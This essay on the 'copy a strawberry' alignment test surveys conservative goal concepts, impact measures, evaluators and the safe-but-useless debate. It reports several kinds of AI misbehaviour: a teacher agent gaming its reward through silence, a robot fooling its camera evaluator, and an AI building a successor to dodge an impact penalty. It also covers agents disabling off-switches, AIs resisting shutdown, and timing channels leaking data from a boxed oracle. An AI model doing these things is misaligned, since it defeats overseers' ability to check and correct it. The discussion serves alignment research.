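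An AI that judges strawberries one at a time would therefore accept the goal state, and an AI that judges them in pairs would probably reject it. Neither would have a conservative plan for reaching it, because conservative planning means choosing familiar methods, and Yudkowsky designed the task so that familiar methods would fail. An AI asked for a burrito, by contrast, could always make one in a kitchen.

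### What the AI could do instead

The AI might refuse. The model implies this if the AI rejects every outcome that would fulfil the order. By refusing, the AI leaves the world as it was and honestly tells people that it found no acceptable solution.

The AI might also put two similar strawberries on the plate. If its concept of "identical" came from things people call identical in everyday life, two strawberries from cloned plants might qualify. The AI would then report success, and people might not notice the mistake, because checking the cells inside a strawberry generally means cutting it up. This mistake is harmless with fruit, but it would be serious with a medicine.

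Finally, it might work out a plan, mark the unfamiliar steps and ask people to approve them before it does anything.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent whose design produces something like the first two responses. The agent learns from rewards and can hand a decision over to a mentor, who may be a person. It assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world might work. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. If that worst result is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose.

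Suppose that some event E has never happened. Among the models is one that agrees with the real world in every way until E occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. The agent's experience so far can't count against this gloomy model, since it has made exactly the same predictions as the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model stays among those that the agent considers, so causing E always has a worst-case score of zero. The agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

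1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the gloomy model divided by w. The result approaches 1 as β does. It holds even if nobody knows how to describe E to the agent.

If E is "two strawberries match cell by cell", the agent treats a harmless match the same way as a catastrophe, because it has experienced neither. If near matches earn some reward, it would probably settle for two strawberries about as similar as any it has already seen. If only a perfect match earns reward, every option has a worst-case score of zero and the agent defers to its mentor, who doesn't know how to make the strawberries either.

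Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and they give an example in which it does better. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads always earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. The agent can therefore improve on familiar actions while avoiding unprecedented events, but this doesn't help with the strawberry task, which requires an unprecedented event. The agent would also need far too much computation to run in a complicated world. The theorem shows that caution about the unfamiliar is a coherent design, but it doesn't give a practical way to build it.

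An AI with only a preference for the familiar would be less safe than this agent. If it had to choose something, it would choose the most natural option available, even if all the options were terrible. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* gives the extreme case of a burrito factory whose machinery can print only burritos that contain hostile microscopic AIs. An AI that picks the most natural printable burrito would have to print one of these. The strawberry task could put an AI in a similar position, since it rules out the ordinary methods and leaves only strange ones.

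### Dangerous cases inside the boundary

The AI might reject harmless things, but Yudkowsky warns in the Arbital article that it might also accept dangerous ones. Even a simple, narrow concept might include a few dangerous cases, and a powerful AI searches a vast number of possibilities for the one that best serves its purpose. If a dangerous case scored highest, the search would find it, so conservatism would have to leave no loopholes.

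The simple model above has at least one loophole of this kind. It sets a minimum for p but no maximum, so it accepts anything that looks *extremely* probable, even if it is far from typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but a typical sequence has about 100 tails. A commenter on the burrito proposal made a similar mistake by suggesting that the AI should make burritos with low information content, which in practice means highly probable ones. The reply was that such burritos would be small, cold and crystalline.

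This also happens in real systems. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on photographs of common objects, such as dogs, trucks and horses, to estimate the probability of images (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). The networks gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed checking whether an input's probability is close to that of normal inputs, instead of whether it is high (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019). This detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

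An AI building matching strawberries would have a reason to exploit this loophole, because the easiest strawberries to match are very uniform ones in which every cell is of the most common type and size. Since each cell would be ordinary, a test based on probability alone might rate the whole fruit highly, even though no plant has ever grown one like it.

In an experiment with a language model, a search found a bad option within an approved range. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studied a common way to keep an AI's behaviour familiar. Developers first train a model to predict what people write, then train it further with rewards while limiting how far it may depart from the original. The researchers had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone, and an empty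 reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the original model that the teacher had to stay close to.

With the looser of two limits, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the teacher received half a mark for each empty reply. Starting this silence used up much of the permitted departure, but continuing it used very little, because a language model gives high probability to continuing an established pattern. With the tighter limit, the teacher still often fell silent. The researchers argue that a real teacher would be unlikely to respond to "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even once in 22,000 conversations. The teacher had stayed close to the *model* of human behaviour but not to human behaviour itself. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred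 the original to the silent teacher in about 89% of cases.

The experiment was small, and its result was bad but not dangerous. Mixtral was nearly state-of-the-art, but the researchers thought the AI systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly the way their theory predicts. The theory should apply better to stronger systems. In a new situation, an open-minded imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to many actions they would never take, especially simple ones. A reward-seeking agent can then choose one of these actions. The researchers prove that for an ideal imitator, more training data tightens the constraint extremely slowly, because new simple situations keep occurring. The strawberry task would involve many such situations.

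Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks for help. The researchers accept that this could limit what a superhuman system achieves. If told to copy a strawberry, such an AI would presumably ask for help almost all the time.

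Arbital suggests another way to close the loopholes, by having the AI treat an outcome as exceptional if it is the only acceptable one with some special property that the AI was searching for. That might catch the one dangerous burrito among many safe ones. But a matching pair of strawberries would also count as exceptional, because among all pairs of ordinary strawberries, only matching pairs have the requested property. A filter strict enough to catch the hidden danger would probably reject the strawberries too.

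### Would a good learner be cautious anyway?

Christiano (2016) doubted that conservatism needed a method of its own. In a March 2016 comment on Arbital, he suggested that an AI should consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the object most *likely* to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like one. A tiny or extreme burrito would not count as a burrito under some of those meanings, so the AI would tend to avoid making it.

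Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that this would have the same effect. Suppose the approved burritos are fresh and the rejected ones are stale. The AI might try to ensure success by removing every trace of staleness and making the burrito far fresher than normal. Or it might learn to predict human judgments and build a weird object whose appearance somehow makes people certain it's a burrito. He allowed that an AI imaginative enough to consider that a burrito can be *too* fresh might end up conservative anyway. But for an AI not far above human ability, he thought aiming directly for conservatism might be easier.

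Three days later, Christiano (2016) separated two cases:

1. People show the AI some burritos and hope that it extends the concept to new objects as they intended.
2. A burrito is whatever a certain evaluator would identify as one, given enough time, and people only hope that the AI makes no mistakes. The evaluator is a process they can actually run.

Christiano felt "hopeless" about the first case. He argued that in the second, the AI would be cautious without any special work on conservative concepts. If an ordinary burrito has a 99.9% chance of passing the evaluation and a strange one has a 60% chance, an AI trying to pass will make the ordinary one. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a good learner will learn it and stick to it.

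Yudkowsky replied that extending a concept cautiously from a few samples seemed *simpler* than defining an ideal standard for burritos. The standard would have to cover every poison that people could detect if they had enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that no AI could tamper with or fool using a poison its builders didn't know about.

A story in the same discussion shows a mild form of this problem. The roboticist Chelsea Finn described a robot that learned to recognize when a block was in a slot and then tried to produce that result. It held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as though it was inside. Her team apparently fixed this by giving the robot the positions of its joints. The robot fooled its evaluator, as Yudkowsky feared, but a slightly better evaluator was enough to stop it.

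Christiano answered that much depends on how strong the evaluator must be. He agreed that it would be hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful. If it only has to be modestly stronger than the AI that makes the burritos, he found the problem "much less scary". The evaluator could check about 1% of the AI's work, chosen at random, and use 50 times as much computing power on each check as the AI used on the work being checked. It could also examine a plan before the AI carried it out, and study the AI's internal computation for signs of a trick. He thought it more likely that a modestly stronger evaluator would be enough, but he wasn't certain, and he called this question the biggest open problem in his approach.

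Christiano seems right that an AI with a reliable evaluator would have a reason to be cautious, but Yudkowsky also seems right that this moves most of the difficulty into the evaluator. A reply in the discussion, evidently Yudkowsky's, adds the practical worry that the two views might imply the same behavior in weak systems, so nobody would learn which was correct until an AI was powerful enough for a mistake to be fatal.

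The disagreement affects whether an AI could do the strawberry task. An AI that judges outcomes by their resemblance to approved examples has no acceptable way to make a matching pair. One that relies on an evaluator's judgment could make something entirely new, as long as it had good grounds to expect the evaluator to approve. But somebody would first have to build an evaluator able to compare millions of cells, examine the plan for making them and notice if the AI was trying to deceive it.

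## Is "copy a strawberry and do nothing else" a fair test of alignment?

An AI that made the two strawberries and then stopped would be a great success for alignment, but a good AI might still fail the test, mostly because of the words "do nothing else". No AI could obey them literally, and one that cared about people might not want to.

### Capability, direction and restraint

Soares reads the task as a test of three things. Copying a strawberry at the cellular level requires a capable AI. Getting it to make a strawberry rather than something else shows that people can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is either corrigible or, he adds, "really well aligned to a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". A corrigible AI leaves the world alone because it accepts limits and correction, while the other kind has learned what people mean by leaving the world alone. Examining the strawberries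 wouldn't reveal which kind of AI made them.

Soares worries that an AI's capability will carry over to new situations but its restraint won't. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games. The AI learns to follow goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. Then it becomes able to master fields like bioengineering. Soares expects it to keep its skill at thinking, because every game rewarded accurate thinking, but to lose its willingness to be switched off, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. If he is right, good behaviour in the games is very weak evidence of what the AI would do when asked to copy a strawberry.

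A commenter under his post asked why an AI wouldn't learn to do excellent science before it learned to pursue goals so persistently. Even if the two skills have the same underlying structure, one could develop much earlier. The commenter pointed out that matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but learning to harness enormous amounts of energy didn't enable people to create enormous amounts of matter. If science does come first, an AI might be able to copy the strawberry before it had much tendency to resist being switched off.

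The test is also far stricter than Soares's own standard of safety. In a footnote, he follows Yudkowsky in calling an advanced AI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI could easily meet that standard and still fail the strawberry task by taking over a laboratory.

Yudkowsky has since described the task more loosely. In a Bankless podcast interview, quoted in alignment researcher Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he asks for a copy of one particular strawberry that would look the same under an ordinary optical microscope, though maybe not under a scanning electron microscope. This gives a rough standard for how closely the cells have to match. The only other condition is that the AI doesn't destroy the world as a side effect, so on this version the AI that took over a laboratory would pass.

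### What counts as "nothing else"?

The atoms for a copied strawberry have to come from somewhere. Even if the AI did all its research in simulation, its computers would use electricity, and it would eventually have to get DNA printed or cells cultured. People who watched the AI work would also remember some of its methods.

One forum commenter made roughly this complaint and said the task's boundaries were unclear. A defender replied that "nothing else" mainly means the AI doesn't steer or directly affect the large-scale state of the world. People could put plenty of equipment in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and have the AI work there. Indirect effects would count against the AI only if it caused them deliberately.

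This makes the task possible but makes success harder to verify. Suppose a technician leaves the stadium with a notebook and founds a company that changes medicine. The AI passes if it merely failed to prevent this, but fails if it wrote the notebook *so that* the technician would found the company. The outside world looks the same in both cases, so a judge would have to know what the AI was trying to do.

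The commenter preferred a test associated with Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. Anyone could check whether it had affected things outside the house. The defender answered that this is much too easy, because the robot could be far less intelligent and a person could even steer it by remote control. That seems right, because avoiding side effects is only evidence of alignment if the machine was capable of causing them.

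Another suggestion was to have the AI think only about the matter inside a small volume of space, such as a sealed room, and never about its operators or itself. People then wouldn't have to define a side effect. But the AI can still do damage outside that space, and one objection was that building with nanotechnology there might release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon. The proposal would therefore also keep the AI only slightly superhuman and perhaps put it in Antarctica or on the Moon. The AI at least wouldn't have designed its waste to escape notice. However, nobody knows how to restrict an AI's thoughts in this way.

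### A measure of side effects

Most research on this problem is aimed at measuring how much an AI changes the world and penalizing it for the changes. The Alignment Forum's entry *low impact* describes a low-impact agent as a task-directed AI that avoids disastrous side effects by trying to avoid all large ones.

The hard part is defining "large". Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) that doesn't need a list of what people care about. It is based on how an action changes the AI's ability to achieve other goals, which the designers can pick at random. The idea is that an AI without a malicious goal mostly has reason to hurt people when doing so makes it better able to get what it wants. An AI that avoids gaining such ability should therefore avoid the worst behaviour.

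The AI receives this score for taking action *a* in situation *s*:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the real task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could achieve the extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal from then on. ∅ means doing nothing at this step. The sum in the denominator scales the penalty, and the designers choose λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts.

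In an invented example, an AI working on the strawberries can do nothing, use its own laboratory bench, or take over nearby laboratories. Its three extra goals are to run machines, stack boxes and collect plants.

| | Do nothing | Use its own bench | Take over laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress on the strawberries | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ability to run machines | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Ability to stack boxes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
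| Ability to collect plants | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Total change in ability | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Penalty if λ = 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Final score | 0 | 0.575 | 0.4 |

Taking over the laboratories earns the most reward but has a lower final score than using the bench. The penalty uses the absolute size of each change, so it applies whether the AI becomes more or less able. This also discourages the AI from disabling an off-switch. If people are about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it with almost no ability to achieve anything, so staying on would be a very large change.

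In this example, the AI takes over the laboratories if λ is below about 0.63 and does nothing if λ is above 24. Designers could start with a very high λ and lower it slowly until the AI acts. The first plan it carries out should then have only as much impact as the task needs. One critic of the measure found this convincing only if the measure tracks what people care about, and thought it rated some harmless things as high-impact.

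Turner and his co-authors tested the idea in tiny grid worlds. In one, the quickest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner where it could not be retrieved, and in another the agent could finish only by disabling its off-switch. The agent with the penalty avoided both actions, whereas an ordinary reward-seeking agent took them. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With just one randomly generated extra goal, their agent still did its tasks and disturbed the surrounding patterns less. The penalty worked in these experiments, but the worlds contained no people and no technology to invent.

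In 2020, Stuart Armstrong pointed out a serious loophole. The penalty covers only the AI's own abilities, so the AI could build a second AI to pursue its goal and then weaken itself to keep its own abilities about where they would otherwise have been. Building more AIs was one of the three dangers that Yudkowsky described to Harris. Turner later studied why so many different goals give an AI a reason to seek power.

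The strawberry task would cause problems for the measure even without a loophole. An AI that learned to build tissue cell by cell would become much better at many other things, so the measure would penalize the invention that the task requires. Designers could lower λ enough to permit the invention, but that might also permit the takeover of the laboratories.

### Freezing the world and undoing the good

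Any such measure has to compare the world with something, and each obvious choice gives the AI a bad incentive.

| Baseline for comparison | Bad incentive |
|---|---|
| The world when the AI was switched on | Stop everything from changing, including changes that have nothing to do with the AI |
| The world as it would be if the AI had never acted | Cancel out the effects of its own success |
| The world if the AI does nothing from now on | Treat damage it has already set in motion as normal |

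Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that cancels out its own success. People ask it to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure lowers the number of deaths, which is a large change, so the AI finds some other way to keep the annual death statistics where they were. In the strawberry task, the corresponding change is the knowledge left behind. Nobody would know how to build a strawberry from cells if the AI had never acted, so the AI might destroy the technicians' notes or ruin their reputations.

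Arbital's example of freezing the world is just as unpleasant. Programmers who see two perfectly matched strawberries will presumably get excited and phone people, all of which counts as impact. To prevent that impact, the AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if the AI had done nothing after hearing its task.

The page also describes a problem that makes the AI too permissive. Weather is chaotic, so almost anything the AI does will eventually move every atom in the atmosphere. A measure that counts how many atoms move would give about the same score to every action, so it wouldn't discourage the AI from moving the atoms where it wants them.

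Turner's measure uses the third baseline, which removes most of the AI's incentive to undo its own success. Once the strawberries exist, they exist whether or not the AI acts, so destroying them would count as a new change. However, the measure then penalizes each step of a plan separately. One critic objected that this treats building a nuclear reactor and then adding safety features very differently from building the safety features first. The reply was that this is desirable, because somebody might switch the AI off halfway. That's a good answer for reactors, but it doesn't address damage already on its way. If the AI has started a fire, doing nothing means letting it burn, so putting it out counts as impact.

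### Endless checking

In the cauldron example, an AI might keep adding water because the probability of success never quite reaches 1. Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where telling an AI to make exactly one million paperclips doesn't limit how much work it does. The AI can always suspect that it "merely hallucinated making the million paperclips", so it keeps counting them and builds more computers to help.

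The AI would stop checking the strawberries if each check had a large enough downside for it. Suppose the strawberries have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each check finds and fixes 90% of the remaining errors. After *n* checks, the chance of an error is 10⁻³ × 10⁻ⁿ, which is never zero, so another check is always worth making if checking has no downside. But if the AI considers each check as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the third check is worthwhile and the fourth isn't.

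People have other things to do, and checking takes time they could spend on those. An AI with several goals may have less reason to stop checking than one might expect. If it wants a designer suit, a handbag and a watch, each could be fake, so it has three things to keep checking.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggested that making an AI's goal urgent might help. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources or improve itself, because that would delay the milk. But after the delivery, the AI may still be unsure whether it succeeded, and since a late delivery is better than none, it still has a reason to check.

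A fixed deadline works better. If the order is for two matching strawberries at noon, nothing the AI does after noon can affect its success, so it has no reason to keep checking. The strawberry task needs a deadline anyway, because the fruit starts to change once picked. For milk, ten minutes is enough, and an AI can't do much to the planet in that time. But inventing the biotechnology for the strawberries could take years, and an AI that finished early would have the rest of that time to make sure it had succeeded. After the deadline, it would have no reason to do further harm or to clean up any it had already done.

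### Would a kind AI fail?

One objection to the task is that an AI with good values wouldn't do it. About 1.8 people die every second, as one forum commenter pointed out, so some 57 million would die if the AI spent a year on strawberries. An AI able to invent advanced biotechnology could presumably save many of them, and if it cared about human life, it would want to. The commenter added that the AI would also have to stand by while other people built dangerous AI. Good values are therefore not enough to pass the test, and passing it might be harder than achieving the alignment humanity needs to survive.

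This point seems to have gone unanswered, although the task's defenders could easily reply that they want a task-directed AI, which doesn't need human values. A decent person can paint a fence while strangers are dying elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because the painter couldn't have saved millions of people by stopping. Still, it suggests that the strawberry task is a reasonable test for Bostrom's "genie" but an unfair one for a "sovereign".

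Whether the task is harder than necessary is a separate question. The defender who proposed the football stadium thought the task resembles the most promising pivotal acts, both in kind and in difficulty. The critic thought any solution to the strawberry problem might be much harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal act. Neither offered much beyond intuition. Yudkowsky's 90% estimate doesn't settle the question because it concerns the looser version of the task.

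### A strange thing to want

The same critic thought a single strawberry is a very unnatural thing for a mind to want. It would be hard to raise a child who cared about copying one strawberry and little else, even with a deep understanding of human motivation. An AI that makes lots of dogs should be much easier to build, because people who care about dogs already exist.

Stopping would be unnatural too. The critic expects a trained AI's goals to grow out of habits that worked in training and that become active again whenever the situation is right. If a certain way of thinking led the AI to breed one puppy, the same thinking would lead it to breed another. The AI would then have a reason to preserve itself so that it could breed the next puppy.

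Pope similarly argues that deep learning is good at instilling behaviour that the training data demonstrate. There are almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but a great many of people following instructions, doing research and supervising AI. He also doesn't want a method that can give an AI any goal at all, since it would work equally well for making an AI obsessed with paperclips.

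Pope thinks the best approach would be to train an AI on broad goals like following instructions, doing science and not disrupting things. People would then supervise it through many steps of largely automated research on strawberries. He says this wouldn't be strawberry alignment, because the AI would have many other values.

But that approach would pass the test as Soares describes it. His test requires that people can get a strawberry out of the AI and have it stop, and the AI can want other things too. Pope's objection is strong against building a mind that values only strawberries, but much weaker against giving an order to a mind that already follows orders. The puppy argument has a similar limit. Ordinary chatbots answer a question and then wait for the next one, so training can produce systems that stop. It is less clear whether they would still stop after a project that took years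 and required them to plan far ahead.

### Are side effects more complicated than values?

Another criticism is that a small task can be less simple than human values, contrary to the usual assumption. One researcher argued in a forum discussion that the goals of a given agent are a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" isn't natural, because the word "undesirable" covers so much.

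A description can be short even if it points at something complicated. People want many different things, but "whatever this person wants" is only four words long because the person supplies the details. A list of every side effect to avoid would be enormous.

The reply, evidently Yudkowsky's, was that pointing at a person doesn't work reliably. An AI would have to learn what people want from data collected while it was still weak, then apply this to choices nobody had considered. No measurement can show whether its answer is right, and a powerful AI could fool or even dismantle the people who rate it. He judged the problem "much, much, much more difficult" than making an AI corrigible. The researcher proposed that the AI consider only people as they were before it was switched on, so that tampering with them later would gain it nothing. Both agreed that the problem is tricky, but the researcher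 thought it was probably tractable.

Another participant defended the limited task on the grounds that nobody is likely to get human values right in the first year or two after building a powerful AI, even if values turn out to be easier in principle. Someone else answered that low impact can't avoid values either, because people have to say which changes matter to them. They would be alarmed by a burnt-down laboratory, for example, but not by two strawberries on a plate.

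That last argument seems the most important. If an AI could work out what people want, "undesirable side effects" would also have a short description: the ones people don't want. The strawberry task would then be no more complicated than human values, but it wouldn't be a way to avoid relying on them. Turner's measure is meant to avoid relying on them by tracking the AI's own power, which is why it can penalize a harmless invention.

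A compromise discussed under LessWrong's entry *Low impact* is to have the AI learn to predict which changes people would object to, instead of giving it a list of forbidden effects. If it predicted badly, it would think that people might object to many things, and would presumably be cautious. The sceptical reply was that no simple concept seems to cover everything an AI shouldn't do and still leave room for a pivotal act. Such a concept would also have to hold up when a powerful AI searched hard for odd exceptions.

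## When does making an AI safe make it useless?

Making an AI safe makes it useless if the job requires more ability than people can safely give the AI. This is a serious objection to using weak or tightly confined AIs for the most ambitious jobs. The objection is often wrong about ordinary jobs, and it doesn't apply to a conservative goal concept, which leaves the AI as capable as before.

Arbital's *Safe but useless* compares making an AI both safe and useful to making safety scissors. Scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage if someone tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber removes the danger, but then the scissors can't cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that only helps if someone can name something very useful to do by cutting clay. Arbital's ideal model of an agent with maximum safety and minimum usefulness is a rock, though Yudkowsky prefers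 a sponge.

### Too weak to help

Neither Arbital nor Yudkowsky sets the objection out formally, but it comes to this:

1. An AI can do a certain job only if its capability is at least U.
2. An AI with the wrong goals becomes dangerous at some lower level D, so D < U.
3. An AI that is safe because it is weak has a capability below D.
4. Therefore an AI that is safe because it is weak can't do the job.

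An AI is **passively safe** if it is too weak to do great harm, whatever it aims at. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether D is lower than U. If D were higher, an AI with capability between the two would be strong enough to help but too weak to be a serious threat.

The first premise depends on the job. An AI can draft letters at a very low U. Yudkowsky is thinking of pivotal acts, and in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he argues that U must be high for those. If people knew how to do the job themselves, they could do it now. They are waiting for AI because they need a system that can work out things they can't. (He also claims that no passively safe system could carry out a pivotal act, which is a separate dispute.)

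This reasoning doesn't account for jobs that people understand but can't finish in time. On faul_sname's estimate, a thousand people might copy the strawberry in a hundred years, so an AI could help just by doing ordinary laboratory work much faster. But an AI that did a century of research in a year might be dangerous because of its speed, even if it weren't especially clever.

The second premise assumes that an AI can't become good at the job without also becoming good at causing harm. If the two abilities were separate, developers could increase one without increasing the other.

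### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's useful abilities can't be separated from its dangerous ones. As an analogy, he says nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving a red car also works on a blue car. He expects the best methods for solving the problems people care about to work equally well on problems they would rather the AI left alone.

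Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to persuasion in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Senior figures in AI had suggested to them that a highly persuasive AI could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. It could do this just by talking, without robots or a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to persuade people who are on their guard, the AI would have to predict their reactions in detail and steer them towards a result they would normally resist. An AI that could do this to politicians could presumably do it to its operators too. Its developers couldn't restrict the skill to politicians, because they train such systems rather than design their parts.

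The analogy works best when two tasks differ only in some irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a car. Persuading a politician is very similar to deceiving an operator, but proving a theorem is much less like taking over a laboratory. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was superhuman at chess and could do nothing else.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that narrow systems are usually unable to change the world *because* they are narrow. They point out that Deep Blue had little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT, a far more general system, made people expect a large one. Their explanation seems plausible, but two examples can't establish it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system that many biologists have found useful.

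Developers seem to find general systems the easiest route to strong mathematics. OpenAI chose a general-purpose system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and its researchers discussed that decision with Scientific American. This supports the red-car argument in practice, since companies that want an AI that is good at mathematics will probably build one that can do a lot else. But it doesn't show that skill at mathematics produces the other abilities. A developer willing to accept slower progress might still build an AI that only proves theorems.

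### Limiting what the AI aims to do

Keeping an AI weak or confining it is a **capability limit**, which restricts what it can do, while a **goal limit** restricts what it aims to do. A conservative goal concept is a goal limit, so an AI that accepts only ordinary burritos could still be powerful enough to build microscopic machines.

Yudkowsky thinks a useful AI will need this kind of safety. In *AGI Ruin*, he says the builders would have to run a system that is *able* to kill everybody but is successfully designed not to. He compares it to a nuclear core that would melt down if its design stopped working. Arbital similarly describes a really safe agent as one that can do anything but chooses to do what its programmers want.

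The argument about weakness therefore misses a conservative goal concept. But someone could make a different objection to it:

1. A certain job requires an unprecedented outcome.
2. An AI with a conservative goal concept rejects unprecedented outcomes.
3. Therefore the AI won't do the job, however capable it is.

An AI with conservative goals that judged the matching strawberries as a pair would probably reject them, even if it knew exactly how to make them. This objection is an inference from combining conservative goals with the strawberry task, and it doesn't appear on Arbital's page on safe but useless proposals.

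| | Capability limit | Goal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A theorem prover that can only answer yes | A cook that accepts only ordinary burritos |
| Why it might be useless | The AI can't do the job | The AI rejects the result that the job requires |
| What would establish this | Every system able to do the job could also do great harm | Every result that would do the job is unlike the approved examples |
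| If people set the limit slightly wrong | The AI is a little stronger than they intended | A powerful AI has a slightly wrong goal |

The claim that a capability limit makes an AI useless for some job would be hard to establish, because it covers every possible design. Tests on today's systems can make it more or less likely, and one system that did the job without being dangerous would refute it. The objection to goal limits is easier to examine on paper, since it doesn't require an estimate of how powerful the AI is. But whether that objection holds depends on which features the AI compares with the approved examples. Several different results might also do the same job, so showing that the AI rejects one of them isn't enough.

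Mistakes in a goal limit are also more dangerous than mistakes in a capability limit. An AI with a small gap in its capability limit is still fairly weak, but a gap in a goal limit may leave a powerful AI searching for the one dangerous case that its goal allows.

### An AI that only reports theorems

Arbital's main example of a useless AI is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. This one can only report that a theorem is provable from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. It would work roughly like this:

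1. People write a mathematical statement in a formal language.
2. The AI looks for a proof inside a sealed computer.
3. A simple program checks each step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the checker sends out a single bit meaning "provable", and nobody sees the proof.

People could trust a theorem that passed the check even if they didn't trust the AI at all, because a false one would fail. They would learn little if the AI returned no proof, since it might have found one and withheld it.

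The AI could tell people almost nothing else. After 4,000 questions, it would have sent at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Arbital specifies that each bit leaves "at some particular time", and the timing could carry more information than the answer. If the AI could choose any second in a three-hour period, its choice would carry about 13 bits (log₂ 10,800). The operators could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

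The AI inside the box might be extremely intelligent, but it is safe because it has hardly any influence on the world. U and D therefore have to measure influence, not intelligence. Arbital considers the arrangement probably safe, but says nobody knows how to save the world by sometimes learning for certain that a theorem is provable.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same criticism of AIs that write proofs for an automatic checker. They call the usual defence a "shell game". Supporters say the AI isn't dangerous because it can only prove theorems, but when asked how it would help, they assume that some theorem, which they can't name, would have an enormous impact.

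One reply is that governments could ban every AI except theorem provers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this might work, but then the ban would protect the world and the theorem prover would contribute nothing. Another reply is that somebody will eventually think of the right theorem to prove. They answer that finding it is the hard part. "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement, and anyone who could define safety precisely enough to prove it would understand intelligence well enough that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof.

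That last point seems too strong as a general rule, because stating a theorem can be far easier than proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line but took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. They may still be right about safety, since nobody has an adequate definition of it. But people can already define smaller properties, such as a program never writing outside its own memory. Proving these could make computers much harder for people and AIs to break into. This seems like a good candidate for a useful task that could be done by cutting clay, although it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI on a different computer.

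### What AI has proved so far

AI systems have now produced a lot of new mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 372 by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and one family can contain several results.

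International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some very ambitious claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Another is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which a certain function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

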